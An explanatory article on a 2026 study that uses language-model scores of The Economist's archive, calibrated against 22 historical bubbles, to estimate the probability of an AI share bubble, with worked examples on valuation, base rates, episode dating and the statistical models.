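# The 22 Historical Bubbles Behind the London Business School and Cambridge AI Bubble Index

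## The study and what it set out to measure

The bubble index measures, month by month, how strongly coverage in *The Economist*, a London weekly founded in 1843, suggests a financial bubble. Economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge built it by having large language models score the magazine's archive. They released the work in November 2026 as working paper 7709559 on SSRN, an online preprint repository. Marco Grotteria, an assistant professor of finance at London Business School, co-wrote the paper. On 25 November, he and Othen presented the findings to business readers on the school's website in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (2026).

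The economists used language models to score some 796,000 articles from 170 years of the magazine, and compared the results with 22 known bubbles in ten countries. Their highest estimate is a 97 per cent probability that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026, as Wilkins reported in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (2026). That figure comes from one of three statistical models, which weigh the article scores differently. The other two give a probability of about 40 per cent, according to The Intellectualist in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (2026). All three use the same scores, so the gap comes from the statistical methods, and 97 per cent is better read as the top of a range than as the study's single answer.

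### What a bubble is, and why it is hard to see

A bubble is a period in which an asset's price rises far above what its expected income justifies. The St. Louis Fed's *What Is an Economic Bubble?* (2026) similarly describes a market price far above the asset's intrinsic value, though it notes that this can be hard to identify. Econlib's *What Are Bubbles?* defines intrinsic value, which economists also call "fundamental value", as the present value of the cash flows the holder expects to receive, including dividends and the eventual sale price. A pound due next year has a lower present value than a pound today, by an amount that depends on the return investors require.

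Suppose a share will pay a dividend of £4 next year. Investors require a return of 8 per cent a year and expect the dividend to grow by 4 per cent a year indefinitely. The present value of all those dividends is next year's dividend divided by the required return minus the growth rate, or 4 / (0.08 − 0.04) = £100. If the share trades at £200, it looks like a bubble. But if investors have good reason to expect growth of 6 per cent, the same formula gives 4 / (0.08 − 0.06) = £200, and the price is fair.

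| Expected dividend growth per year | Value of the share today | Dividend in year five |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | £80 | £4.50 |
| 4% | £100 | £4.68 |
| 5% | £133 | £4.86 |
| 6% | £200 | £5.05 |
| 7% | £400 | £5.24 |

From the top row to the bottom, the value rises fivefold, while the fifth-year dividend rises by 74p. After five years, the dividends would barely help an investor tell a fair price from a doubled one, and company profits often swing by more than that for ordinary reasons. The required return is no easier to observe. If growth stays at 4 per cent and the required return falls from 8 to 6 per cent, the share is again worth £200.

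An excessive price can last if buyers can resell at a higher one. Suppose dividends grow by 4 per cent a year, so that the share is worth £100, but somebody pays £200. That buyer still earns 8 per cent if the next one pays £212 a year later, because the £4 dividend brings the total to £216. By then the fundamental value has reached only £104, so the excess has grown from £100 to £108. The excess must keep growing by 8 per cent a year, twice as fast as the dividends, for each later buyer to earn the same return. As long as it does, none of the buyers has lost money, and outsiders find it hard to distinguish the share from one whose prospects keep improving.

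The biggest unknown for AI companies is their growth rate. The researchers stress that the technology is highly productive and that investors are still working out what it is worth, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026).

Economists who study bubbles usually work around the problem by using several imperfect measures together. Saadaoui and his co-authors (2026) do this for US shares in *When Does Monetary Tightening Deflate a Stock-Market Bubble?* They start with a valuation measure based on dividend yields, test it for bursts of explosive growth, and check their results against a long-run ratio of prices to earnings. They claim to have found "bubble-like" episodes, but not to have observed fundamental value without error.

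CEIBS's *AI Bubble* recounts that on a single day in October 2025, the Bank of England warned of elevated risks to share prices and Goldman Sachs came to a different conclusion. Whether a market was in a bubble can also remain unsettled years later. The US housing boom of the mid-2000s is one of the 22 episodes behind the index, but in 2022 the Chicago Fed's *Confessions of a Repentant Bubble Theorist* still described it only as a boom "that many believe was a bubble".

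### Fama's objection

Some economists doubt that the word "bubble" refers to anything. The best known is Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics for his work on the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that asset prices reflect all available information. Briefly's *Are we in an AI bubble?* quotes him as telling the *Planet Money* podcast in 2013, "The word bubble drives me nuts, frankly." He also challenged his colleagues to predict the next bubble.

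Fama argues that if bubbles are real and measurable, investors should be able to observe something while prices are still high that predicts poor returns. He looked at extreme price gains in the historical record and found that, on average, unusually low returns did not follow. "You have to be able to predict that there is some end to it," he said in a 2016 interview quoted in Schwab's *What Is a Market Bubble?*, adding that every test so far had failed. The way people collect examples strengthens his objection. They call a steep rise a bubble if it ends in a collapse, but credit a successful industry if the gains hold, so anyone who studies only bubbles will conclude that steep rises end badly.

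Goetzmann and colleagues, in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, define a bubble as a large boom followed by a crash that reverses the gains. That is easy to measure, but it means that nobody can confirm a bubble until it is over. Under the definition based on expected income, a bubble can exist for years before any crash, so it makes sense to ask whether AI shares were in one in September 2026. However, the answer depends on a value that nobody can observe.

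Fama's demand is also somewhat stricter than the definition requires, since a price can be far too high without anyone being able to say when it will fall. Still, overpricing should reduce later returns. If the £200 share in the example never crashes, and its price grows at the same rate as its dividends, the holder earns 2 per cent a year in dividends and 4 per cent in growth, or 6 per cent instead of the required 8. An index that detects overpricing should therefore have some power to forecast weak returns, at least over long periods. High readings in months that historians have labelled as bubbles are not enough to show that the index works, because the historians knew what happened afterwards.

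### Bubble, crash and recession

The 97 per cent figure is the probability that a bubble existed. Much of the coverage treated it as a forecast of a crash (a large, fast fall in prices) or a recession (a broad decline in output and employment). The school's own publicity encouraged this reading. The headline of the article by Grotteria and Othen links a bursting bubble to a "major market collapse", and its summary advises leaders to prepare for a crash. The headline on Wilkins's piece suggested that the bubble might be bursting "at this exact moment", although the probability in the article is that of a bubble in September. The Intellectualist correctly pointed out that none of the study's figures measures the chance of an imminent crash or an economic downturn.

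The claims probably merged because AI shares were already falling when the study appeared. On 27 November, 中财网 put shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, about 48 per cent below their peak. That fall was independent of the index.

A useful forecast of a crash gives a size and a date, so that people can check it later. Colliander's *AI-bubblan kan spricka* (2026) reports one from James Reilly of the research firm Capital Economics. Reilly expected the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to end 2026 at 8,250 points and then fall 21 per cent, to 6,500, by the end of 2027. He thought the data were consistent with a late-stage bubble, but expected prices to rise a further 7.7 per cent before they fell. Investors who correctly identify a bubble can still lose a lot of money if they misjudge when it will burst. According to CEIBS, the fund manager Julian Robertson foresaw the technology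 bubble of the late 1990s but closed his fund just before the bubble burst.

Converting the probability of a bubble into the probability of a crash requires knowing how often a crash follows within a given time, both when there is a bubble and when there is none. Suppose, for illustration, that a crash follows within six months of 25 per cent of bubble months (those within the dates of one of the 22 episodes) and 4 per cent of normal months (all others). A 97 per cent probability of a bubble then implies a crash probability of about 24 per cent (0.97 × 25 + 0.03 × 4 ≈ 24.4), and a 40 per cent probability implies about 12 per cent. Under these assumptions, a crash within six months is unlikely even when a bubble is almost certain.

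The 97 per cent figure does not measure the chance of a recession. Falling share prices have to affect spending, lending and jobs before the wider economy shrinks, and the size of that effect varies widely. The US recession that followed the dot-com crash lasted eight months in 2001, while the one that followed the housing boom began in December 2007 and lasted eighteen. *Economic Bubbles Can Be Constructive* (Bernstein, Kovvali and Zhang, 2026) argues that some bubbles may even help long-term growth. It separates these constructive bubbles from destructive ones, and its proposals for government and financial institutions aim to limit the damage from the destructive kind.

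### Why a score needs past episodes

The economists behind the study measure how financial journalists write about markets and examine whether the writing was different during past bubbles. This lets them avoid estimating companies' fundamental value. If a language model rates a month's articles at 0.6 on a scale of speculative excitement, readers can't tell whether that is alarming without knowing how the model scored other months and what happened in those months.

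Months can be ranked by comparing them with one another. *Speculation in the UK, 1785-2019* (Quinn, Turner and Walker, 2025) uses a monthly index built from the business and financial reporting in *The Times* to divide British history into four epochs of speculation. Converting a score into a probability of a bubble, such as 40 or 97 per cent, also requires months in which economists already know whether there was a bubble. The 22 episodes provide those months.

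Known outcomes matter all the more because the press warns of trouble so often. Wilkins quotes Grotteria as saying, "The press cries wolf all the time. But sometimes, the wolf does come." The study found that financial journalists' writing implied, on average, a 20 per cent chance of a major crash within six months, 中财网 reports, but such crashes followed only 5.7 per cent of the time. The implied chance was about three and a half times as high as this base rate, which is how often crashes happen overall, before considering any signal.

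Calibration corrects this kind of error by adjusting a signal so that events with a stated probability of 20 per cent happen about 20 per cent of the time. But a well-calibrated signal can still be uninformative. A forecaster who announced a 5.7 per cent chance of a crash every month would be perfectly calibrated over the whole period and would never have warned anyone. To be useful, the index must also have higher readings before trouble than at other times. This is the point of Grotteria's remark that the question is whether journalists are warning "louder than usual".

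The 5.7 per cent is a base rate for crashes. Bubble months have a separate base rate, which strongly affects what any reading means. If 100 of 1,000 months are bubble months, and a high score appears in 60 per cent of bubble months and 10 per cent of normal ones, then 60 high scores come from bubble months and 90 from normal months. A high score therefore means a 40 per cent chance of a bubble, which is four times the base rate. The two lower readings for September 2026 should also be compared with a base rate. They are about 40 per cent, which is far above the historical average, according to a report by the Swedish business channel EFN summarised in Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026).

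If 300 of the 1,000 months are bubble months instead, and everything else, including the articles and the language model, stays the same, then 180 bubble months and 70 normal months get high scores. A month with a high score now has a 72 per cent chance of being a bubble month. The chance differs between the two cases only because the economists count a different number of months as part of a bubble, which depends on which episodes they include and when they judge each one to have begun and ended.

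## The 22 historical bubbles and how they were chosen

Press coverage of the study names only four of the 22 bubbles. Techkoll mentions the British railway mania of the 1840s, the dot-com bubble and the US housing boom before 2008, and Wilkins quotes a sentence from the paper that adds the US savings and loan crisis. The coverage doesn't include the dates the economists gave each episode or the rule they used to choose them. The table below covers the four named episodes, with dates taken from market history that may differ from the study's.

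| Episode | Country | Main asset | Start of rise | Peak | Later low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway mania | Britain | Railway shares | 1843 | August 1845 | 1850 |
| Savings and loan crisis | US | Commercial property | Early 1980s | No agreed month | Early 1990s |
| Dot-com bubble | US | Technology shares | 1995 | March 2000 | October 2002 |
| Housing boom | US | Houses | Late 1990s | Mid-2006 | Early 2012 |

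The archive's dates rule out some candidates for the unnamed episodes. According to Techkoll, the articles run from 1843 to 2013. Each episode needs matching articles, so the South Sea bubble of 1720 is too early and the Chinese share boom of 2014–15 is too late. The episodes also span ten countries, so if Britain and the United States are two of them, at least eight of the unnamed episodes took place elsewhere.

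The savings and loan crisis fits the definition of a bubble awkwardly. Savings and loan associations were US lenders that took in deposits and lent the money as mortgages, mostly at rates fixed for decades. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, the associations had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. Congress responded by letting them make riskier loans, and many financed offices and shopping centres, notably in Texas. More than 1,000 failed between 1986 and 1995.

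A commercial property boom occurred in the middle of this episode, but the early losses came from interest rates rather than overpriced assets. The bubble months fall mainly in the first half of the 1980s if the economists dated the episode by the property boom, but many come after property prices had turned down if they dated it by the failures.

### Other lists of bubbles

The best-known comparable list is in *Bubbles and Central Banks* (Brunnermeier and Schnabel, 2015), which reviews 23 prominent bubbles of the past 400 years. None of the coverage supports the idea that the index borrowed its list from there, despite the similar totals. *Bubbles and Central Banks* includes the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s and the Mississippi bubble, a French share boom that collapsed in 1720, both more than a century before the first issue of *The Economist*. At most 21 of its episodes could therefore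 appear in the index's list, so at least one of the 22 must come from somewhere else, unless the index counts one episode as two.

Brunnermeier and Schnabel also had a different purpose, which was to learn whether central banks should act against a bubble while it is growing or deal with the damage after it bursts. They therefore needed episodes with a record of what the authorities did. A study of journalism needs episodes that a London magazine wrote about at the time. Large financial crises often meet both requirements, but a boom in a small market that ended without a banking panic is less likely to.

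Some economists identify bubbles by applying a rule to prices rather than choosing episodes by hand. Goetzmann and colleagues, whose definition requires a crash that reverses the boom, try thresholds for the boom from 50 per cent in three years to a doubling, and find that bubbles are extremely rare. Under such a rule, whether a famous episode counts as a bubble can depend on where the measurement starts. Queirós recounts that the Nasdaq, a US share index with many technology companies, rose almost sixfold from October 1995 to March 2000 and then fell by 77 per cent, which still left it well above its 1995 level. But the crash wiped out all of the gain since the spring of 1997.

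Statistical tests can also date bubbles automatically. They search a price series for stretches of explosive growth, in which each rise tends to lead to a larger one, and mark where each stretch begins and ends. Two versions of the test gave different results for US share prices from 1871 to 2010. The newer version found the well-known episodes, while the older one found far fewer. Using a rule makes the choice of episodes easier to check, but the selection still depends on which rule researchers choose.

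### The railway mania

British railway shares roughly doubled between the start of 1843 and August 1845. The economy was recovering from a slump, the first main lines were paying good dividends, and the Bank of England had lowered its lending rate to 2.5 per cent in September 1844. Safe government bonds paid only about 3 per cent.

Investors in new railway companies typically paid a deposit of about a tenth of the share's price and owed the rest as construction went ahead, which magnified their gains. For a £50 share, the deposit might be £5. If the value of a fully paid share rose to £55, the investor's stake doubled to £10, although the share price had risen by only 10 per cent. The investor still owed £45, however, and many people had signed up for more shares than they could pay for.

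People at the time could see much of this. Newspapers printed share prices, and every new line needed an Act of Parliament, so anyone could count the proposals. In November 1845, *The Times* published a tally of 1,263 projected railways that would cost £563 million, roughly the country's annual income. Shares had already been falling for three months by then, so anyone who wanted the total before the peak would have had to add it up themselves.

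In the summer of 1845, however, established railways were earning enough for their shares to look reasonably priced, and their dividends held up for some time afterwards. Those prices did not account for how hundreds of competing lines would reduce profits. In terms of the share formula in the previous section, investors could observe the dividend correctly and still badly misjudge its growth.

The Bank raised its rate to 3 per cent on 16 October 1845, and the fall in shares became a panic. Parliament still passed 272 railway Acts in 1846. As construction went on, companies demanded the money shareholders still owed them, and shareholders sold what they had in order to pay. By 1850, railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. Britain's network had meanwhile grown from about 2,000 miles to 6,000.

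The railway mania is a poor test of the index because *The Economist* first appeared in September 1843, when the rise in shares was already under way. In 1845 the magazine had only two years of issues, nearly all from the boom, so there is no normal period before the bubble to compare its warnings with. The economists can compare them with later decades instead, but those articles had not been written at the time of the mania.

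Extensive coverage of financial markets in the British press was new in the 1840s, and specialist railway papers had a strong motive to encourage the boom because they earned a lot from advertisements for new companies. Critics accused *The Times* and *The Economist* of causing the collapse with hostile editorials. If there was any truth in this, the articles that the language models score helped cause the fall as well as being a sign of it.

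### The American housing boom

A national index of US house prices rose by about 85 per cent between January 2000 and mid-2006. The Federal Reserve had cut its main interest rate to 1 per cent by June 2003 and kept it there for a year, which made mortgages cheap. Lenders also made more subprime loans, which went to borrowers with weak credit records. They sold many of the loans to banks that bundled them into securities, so the lender often lost nothing if the borrower later defaulted.

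House prices then fell by 27 per cent over five and a half years. The fall ruined many borrowers and several large banks, but it reversed only about 60 per cent of the rise since 2000. If a crash had to wipe out the whole gain, the episode that caused the worst financial crisis since the 1930s would not count as a bubble.

Warnings appeared well before house prices peaked. *Where the Wild Things Are*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, cites newspaper reports on the risks of subprime lending from December 2004 and April 2005. *USA Today* published the earlier one, headlined "Subprime loan market grows despite troubles", about a year and a half before the peak. In June 2005, *The Economist* described the worldwide rise in house prices as the biggest bubble in history.

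The Cleveland paper points out that many official measures of financial risk developed after the crisis show excessive risk-taking only at the end of a credit boom, when regulators can do little by intervening except set off the bust. Loans made during a boom look sound while house prices are rising, because a borrower who cannot pay can sell the house at a profit. The best argument for reading newspapers systematically is probably that, long before any of a lender's loans go bad, a reporter can describe how it has stopped checking incomes.

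Respectable opinion was still divided, and the press in 2005 carried both views. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told Congress that October that the rise in house prices largely reflected strong economic fundamentals. Incomes and employment were growing, and national house prices had not fallen substantially since the Depression. Prices peaked in 2006, and Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose failure turned the downturn into a panic, collapsed in 2008.

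### Japan in the late 1980s

The coverage mentions only British and American episodes. Japan's late-1980s boom is an obvious candidate for the list because it was among the largest of the twentieth century and *The Economist* reported on it extensively, but its inclusion is unconfirmed.

In September 1985, five governments agreed in New York to push down the dollar. The yen rose so fast that Japanese exporters struggled, and the Bank of Japan cut its lending rate to 2.5 per cent by February 1987 and kept it there for more than two years. The Nikkei 225, the main index of Japanese shares, rose from about 12,600 at the time of the agreement to 38,916 on 29 December 1989. Commercial land prices in Japan's six largest cities at least tripled over roughly the same period. Companies borrowed against their land to buy shares and more land, so each market supported the other.

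Japanese shares traded at about 60 times annual earnings near the peak, several times the usual multiple in New York. The telephone company NTT offered shares to the public in February 1987 at ¥1.2 million each, and the price passed ¥3 million within about two months.

But defenders of the prices had real arguments. Japanese companies owned large blocks of each other's shares, which made ordinary comparisons of prices with earnings misleading. Interest rates were low, and Tokyo seemed likely to need far more office space as a world financial centre. The Nikkei had also recovered from a 15 per cent fall on 20 October 1987, the day after Wall Street's worst one-day crash, and had regained all its losses by the following spring. Investors who took that fall as the end of the bubble missed a further two years of gains.

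The central bank began raising rates in May 1989 and reached 6 per cent in August 1990. By October 1990 the Nikkei had lost almost half its value, and in August 1992 it stood at 14,309, down 63 per cent from its peak. Land prices did not start falling until 1990–91, so the bubble's peak comes a year or more later if it is dated by land prices instead of share prices.

### Booms that ended well

If Japanese profits had grown enough to justify the share prices of 1989, historians would describe the late 1980s as a time when investors recognised the country's success. Fama's objection therefore applies to any list of known bubbles, because such a list will leave out most booms that did not collapse.

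Many booms did not end in a crash. Australian house prices more than doubled between 1996 and 2003, amid warnings of a crash, and then levelled off. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that about three in four technology booms that required large physical construction ended in a bust, so about a quarter did not.

The study counts booms that ended well among the normal months, where a high score is a false alarm. This makes the comparison fairer than one that includes only booms that ended badly. It is still a weak test of what matters most in 2026, which is telling whether a boom will end badly, because most normal months are quiet and a boom is easy to tell from a quiet period.

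Suppose an index gives a high score in 60 per cent of bubble months. Of 1,000 normal months, 100 belong to booms that ended well, and the index gives a high score in 60 per cent of those too. The other 900 months are quiet, and the index gives a high score in only 4 per cent of them.

| Type of month | Months | High scores | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Boom that ended well | 100 | 60 | 60% |
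| Quiet | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| All normal months | 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% |

High scores are more than six times as common in bubble months as in normal ones. The index's ranking accuracy, the chance that a random bubble month scores higher than a random normal month, with ties counted as half, is about 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the accuracy is exactly 50 per cent when bubbles are compared with booms that ended well, so the index detects excitement but not whether it is justified.

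There is little dispute that 2026 has seen an AI boom, but it is unclear whether the boom will end in a collapse. The economists' list of 22 bubbles would therefore be more informative if they had also listed booms that rose as fast but did not collapse, and reported the index's scores for them.

Press coverage may also have influenced which booms became famous. Historians use old newspapers and magazines to study past markets, so an episode that *The Economist* called a mania had a better chance of entering the textbooks than one it ignored. To the extent that this happened, the index matches the list partly because both draw on the same journalism. The problem is likely to be worse for smaller countries, for which a London magazine may be one of the few English sources.

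### Where a bubble begins and ends

Besides choosing the episodes, the economists have to decide when each bubble began so that they can label months, and usually no clear event marks the start. Prices rose for good reasons at first, then for worse ones, and the change is visible only afterwards, if at all. A historian could start the dot-com bubble in December 1996, when Robert Shiller, an economist known for his work on speculative markets, warned that US shares were overpriced. Other possible starting points are the rise in the Nasdaq more than a year earlier and late 1998, when internet shares took off.

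A one-year difference in dating the US housing boom can matter. Suppose one economist dates it from January 2002 to December 2007, and another starts it in January 2003. They disagree only about 2002, an unusual year in which technology shares were still falling, the telecommunications company WorldCom filed for bankruptcy after an accounting fraud, and the financial press was full of articles about speculation and its consequences. An index built from such articles might well be high in 2002 for reasons unrelated to housing.

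Suppose it gives high scores in 6 of those 12 months, 36 of the 60 months from 2003 to 2007, and 10 of 100 other months that both economists call normal. Suppose also that neither economist counts 2002 as part of the dot-com bubble.

| | Start in January 2002 | Start in January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble months | 72 | 60 |
| Bubble months with high scores | 42 (58%) | 36 (60%) |
| Normal months | 100 | 112 |
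| Normal months with high scores | 10 (10%) | 16 (14%) |
| Chance that a high score falls in a bubble | 81% | 69% |

With the earlier start date, the index appears to have warned of the housing bubble from its first year. With the later one, the same six high scores become false alarms, and the chance that a high score means a bubble drops by 12 percentage points, even though the articles and scores are identical in both columns. Moving one episode's start by a year would matter much less across all 22, but most of the start dates could easily be wrong by a year, and the errors may lean in one direction. An economist who uses old newspapers to find the start of a bubble will tend to choose the date when journalists began to worry.

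End dates may matter even more. A bubble that ends at the peak is harder for the index to detect, because prices are still rising. If the bubble months continue to the low, they include the crash, which is easier to detect because the financial press is reporting it. Using the low adds more than four years of bubble months after August 1845 for the railway mania, and more than five years after mid-2006 for US houses. Under the definition based on expected income, a bubble ends when the price returns to what the asset is worth. This happens somewhere between the peak and the low, since prices can fall below that value in a panic.

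### Shares and property

The list includes both share and property bubbles, which behave differently. Share prices change by the second and can halve in a few months. Houses sell slowly, and owners often refuse to accept a lower price, so housing booms tend to rise and fall over many years. A property bubble therefore usually adds more bubble months than a share bubble and has more influence on what the statistical models treat as typical. Journalists also use different words for the two, writing about mortgages and lending standards in property bubbles and about new share issues and day traders in share bubbles.

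Some evidence supports combining them. Brunnermeier and Schnabel found that the severity of the crisis after a bubble depends less on the type of asset than on how buyers paid for it, and that the worst crises followed booms financed by debt. Railway investors who owed nine-tenths of a share's price resembled American home buyers who had put down almost nothing. On this view, it makes sense to compare AI with past episodes by their borrowing. Warren and Gildea note that outside money, much of it debt, is funding AI data centres, which makes the housing boom a more relevant comparison than a simple split between shares and property would suggest.

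But that finding is about the damage after a bubble bursts, and the index is supposed to detect bubbles before they burst. A model could learn the language of property booms well without getting any better at recognising an overpriced technology share. The readings for AI depend mostly on the share bubbles among the 22, or on whatever journalism about property and journalism about shares have in common, and the number of share bubbles is unknown.

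### Twenty-two events, hundreds of months

If the 22 episodes lasted three years each on average, they would supply 792 bubble months, but the months within an episode are not independent evidence. The magazine's writers, its readers' worries and the prices they discussed changed little between May and June 2005, so if the index was high in one of those months, it was probably high in the other.

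Statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent observations would carry the same information. With *N* months in groups of *m*, and an average correlation of *r* between months in the same group, the effective number is *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). Here *N* is 792 and *m* is 36.

| Correlation within an episode | Effective number of observations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 792 |
| 0.5 | 43 |
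| 0.8 | 27 |
| 1 | 22 |

Even a moderate correlation between observations removes most of the effective sample size. Suppose an index gave a clear signal in 16 of the 22 episodes, or 73 per cent. If the episodes are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 52 to 87 per cent. Wrongly treating 792 months as independent, with the same 73 per cent success rate, would narrow the interval to about 70 to 76 per cent, but only because it would count the same episodes many times.

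Twenty-two may overstate the number of independent cases, because a list covering ten countries could easily include several national versions of one worldwide boom. House prices rose together in the United States, Britain, Spain and Ireland in the early 2000s, helped by low interest rates and the same international banks, and technology shares rose across most rich countries in the late 1990s. *The Economist* would have covered these national booms in the same issues, sometimes in the same article, so four such entries would provide little more evidence than one.

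The economists can reduce the problem by leaving out one whole episode at a time, fitting their models to the other 21, and checking whether the index detects the missing one. If they leave out random months instead, the models will already have been fitted to data from the months just before and after. For overlapping national booms, they would need to leave out the entire worldwide episode. Even with both precautions, the sample is still only 22 episodes, and even fewer are booms in the shares of companies building a new technology, which are the most important comparison for AI.

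## How articles in The Economist became a monthly index

According to Roush's *Business journalists and bubbles* (2026), Grotteria wrote the paper with Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of Cambridge. The 22 episodes are a small sample, but the economists started with about 796,000 articles. They used a language model to select the articles about financial markets and score each one on several signs of speculation. They then combined the scores by month and used three statistical models to turn the monthly figures into probabilities.

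Journalists have reported this outline but few technical details. They have not identified the language model, the questions it was given or the scales it used, and have named only one of the three statistical models. The best guide to the other steps is how economists usually do this kind of work.

### Choosing the articles

Wilkins reports that about 468,000 articles, or 59 per cent of the total, contained "substantive discussions of financial markets". If the archive covers 170 years of weekly issues, that is about 53 of the roughly 90 articles in each issue, or about 230 a month.

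Economists used to filter articles like this with keyword lists, which work badly over such a long period because vocabulary changes. In the 1840s, "scrip" usually meant the certificate for a partly paid railway share, and a list of modern financial terms would miss it. "Stock" would bring in articles about cattle and warehouses. A language model can use the rest of the article to tell these meanings apart, but it was trained on far more modern prose than Victorian prose and probably makes more mistakes with the older articles. Scanning errors in old print add to the problem.

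The filter affects the index even when it works as intended. Suppose 50 articles in a month discuss share prices and have an average speculation score of 0.4. If the filter also keeps 50 routine reports on grain prices and bank reserves, all scoring zero, the month's average falls to 0.2. The magazine printed a lot of commercial data in the nineteenth century and much less later, so a loose filter would make early bubbles look milder than recent ones.

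### Scoring an article

The language model looked for language about excessive speculation, worries about valuations, warnings from regulators and mania among investors, according to 中财网. Wilkins describes scores for whether specific financial indicators were present and how intense speculative narratives were, which suggests a mix of yes-or-no questions and graded scales.

These signs can appear in articles with opposite moods. A cheerful article about clerks getting rich on railway shares is evidence of mania, and a gloomy one about absurd prices is evidence of worry over valuations. An ordinary sentiment score from negative to positive would put the two at opposite ends and could average them to zero. Scoring each sign separately lets both articles raise the index.

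The wording of the questions matters because, unless they ask specifically about current conditions, the language model may give a high score to an article about past mania, such as a 1995 article about the South Sea bubble of 1720. The same problem arises after every crash, when the press publishes long accounts of the mania that preceded it.

Wilkins calls the language model "specially-trained". This may mean that the economists trained an existing model further on articles that people had already scored, in which case the index partly reflects those people's judgement. It may instead mean that they wrote detailed instructions for a general-purpose model, in which case the index depends more on what the model had already learned about bubbles. They could check either version by having several people score a few hundred articles from different decades and comparing their scores with the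 model's.

The economists most likely also asked the language model to estimate from each article how probable a crash was, then averaged the answers. The implied chance of a crash within six months averaged about 20 per cent and never fell below 12 per cent in 170 years, according to Toby Nangle of the *Financial Times*, whom Roush quotes.

If so, some of the press's apparent tendency to raise false alarms could come from the language model. Many financial articles have no bearing on whether markets will collapse, but the model still has to give a number for each. Suppose it gives 10 per cent for all of these articles, which make up half of the total, and the other half average 30 per cent. The overall average is then 20 per cent. An average that never falls below 12 per cent is consistent with 170 years of journalists worrying about crashes, but a model that defaults to 10 per cent would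 also produce it. The economists could tell the two apart by giving the model articles unrelated to markets and checking its estimates.

### From articles to months

The simplest way to get a monthly figure is to average the scores of all the month's articles, but an average hides how the scores are distributed. If 10 of 200 articles are alarming enough to score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the average is 0.14, the same as in a month when every article scores 0.14. Counting the share of articles above a threshold such as 0.5 would separate the two months, at 5 per cent and zero, but would miss a small rise in concern across the whole magazine.

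In a passage Wilkins quotes, the economists write that a bubble is much more likely when the intensity of reporting "rises well above its own history". A common way to measure how far a month's figure is above its history is to subtract the long-run average and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the figures usually vary. If the average is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.04, a month at 0.30 is 2.5 standard deviations above average.

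The result depends on the period used for comparison. If financial writing has become more colourful and the average for the past 30 years is 0.26, the same month is only one standard deviation above the recent norm. Using the whole archive also lets later articles affect earlier readings, because a reading for 1845 is compared with an average for 1843–2013, which includes the following 168 years. An index that used only the months up to each date would show what a reader could have known at the time, but it would have almost no earlier data to compare with the railway mania.

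### The dynamic factor model

The 97 per cent figure comes from a dynamic factor model, according to the Russian state news agency in Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026). Such a model assumes that several series move together because they all depend on one hidden quantity, called the common factor, which changes slowly. In its simplest form it has two equations:

xᵢₜ = λᵢfₜ + eᵢₜ

fₜ = φfₜ₋₁ + uₜ

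In the first equation, xᵢₜ is the score for sign *i* in month *t*, measured from its long-run average, and fₜ is the factor in that month. The loading, λᵢ, is how strongly the sign responds to the factor, and eᵢₜ is noise that affects only that sign. In the second equation, φ, usually between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the factor that carries over from one month to the next, and uₜ is the part that is new that month.

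Only the scores are observable, so a computer searches for the loadings and the value of φ that make them most likely. It then estimates the factor for each month by predicting it from the previous month and correcting the prediction with the new scores, making smaller corrections when the scores are noisier.

Suppose there are three equally noisy signs. Speculation has a loading of 1, valuation worries 0.8 and regulatory warnings 0.6. The factor starts at zero, φ is 0.8, and the noise levels give the prediction and the new scores equal weight.

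| Month | Speculation | Valuation worries | Regulatory warnings | Factor from scores alone | Factor predicted from last month | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 1.28 |

To get the factor from the scores alone, the computer multiplies each score by its loading, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the squared loadings, which is 1 + 0.64 + 0.36 = 2. In month 2 this gives (2.0 + 0.4 + 0) / 2 = 1.2. The prediction is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, and the estimate is halfway between 0.20 and 1.2.

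The estimate nearly doubles from month 2 to month 3, even though the speculation score stays the same. In month 2 the other signs barely support the jump in speculation, so the model treats much of it as noise. In month 3 all three signs are high, and the previous month was already somewhat high. Discounting isolated jumps suits journalism, where a single scandal can fill an issue with articles about reckless investors and be forgotten within weeks.

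These two equations do not use the 22 episodes. The loadings depend only on which signs rise and fall together, so the factor measures whatever moves most of the signs at once. That could be speculation, but it could also be general anxiety about finance, which is high during banking panics and recessions too.

There are also two ways to estimate the factor for a past month. A filtered estimate uses only scores up to that month, while a smoothed estimate also uses later ones. Smoothed estimates are more accurate for past months, but one for March 2000 would include articles written after technology shares had started to fall. An estimate for September 2026, made soon afterwards, would include almost no later articles. A fair comparison of the two months needs filtered estimates for both, and the coverage of the study does not specify which kind the economists used.

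### Turning the factor into a probability

A factor of 1.28 has no meaning outside the model. The usual way to turn it into a probability is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

probability of a bubble = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bf))

Here *f* is the factor, *e* is the constant of about 2.718, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen so that the curve fits the historical record. Fitting the curve requires knowing which months were bubble months, and the 22 episodes provide this. The value of *a* sets the probability when the factor is at its average, and *b* sets how fast the probability rises as the factor increases.

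| Factor | Probability if *a* = −2 and *b* = 2 | Probability if *a* = −2 and *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 0.70 | 35% | 21% |
| 1.28 | 64% | 33% |
| 2.75 | 97% | 68% |

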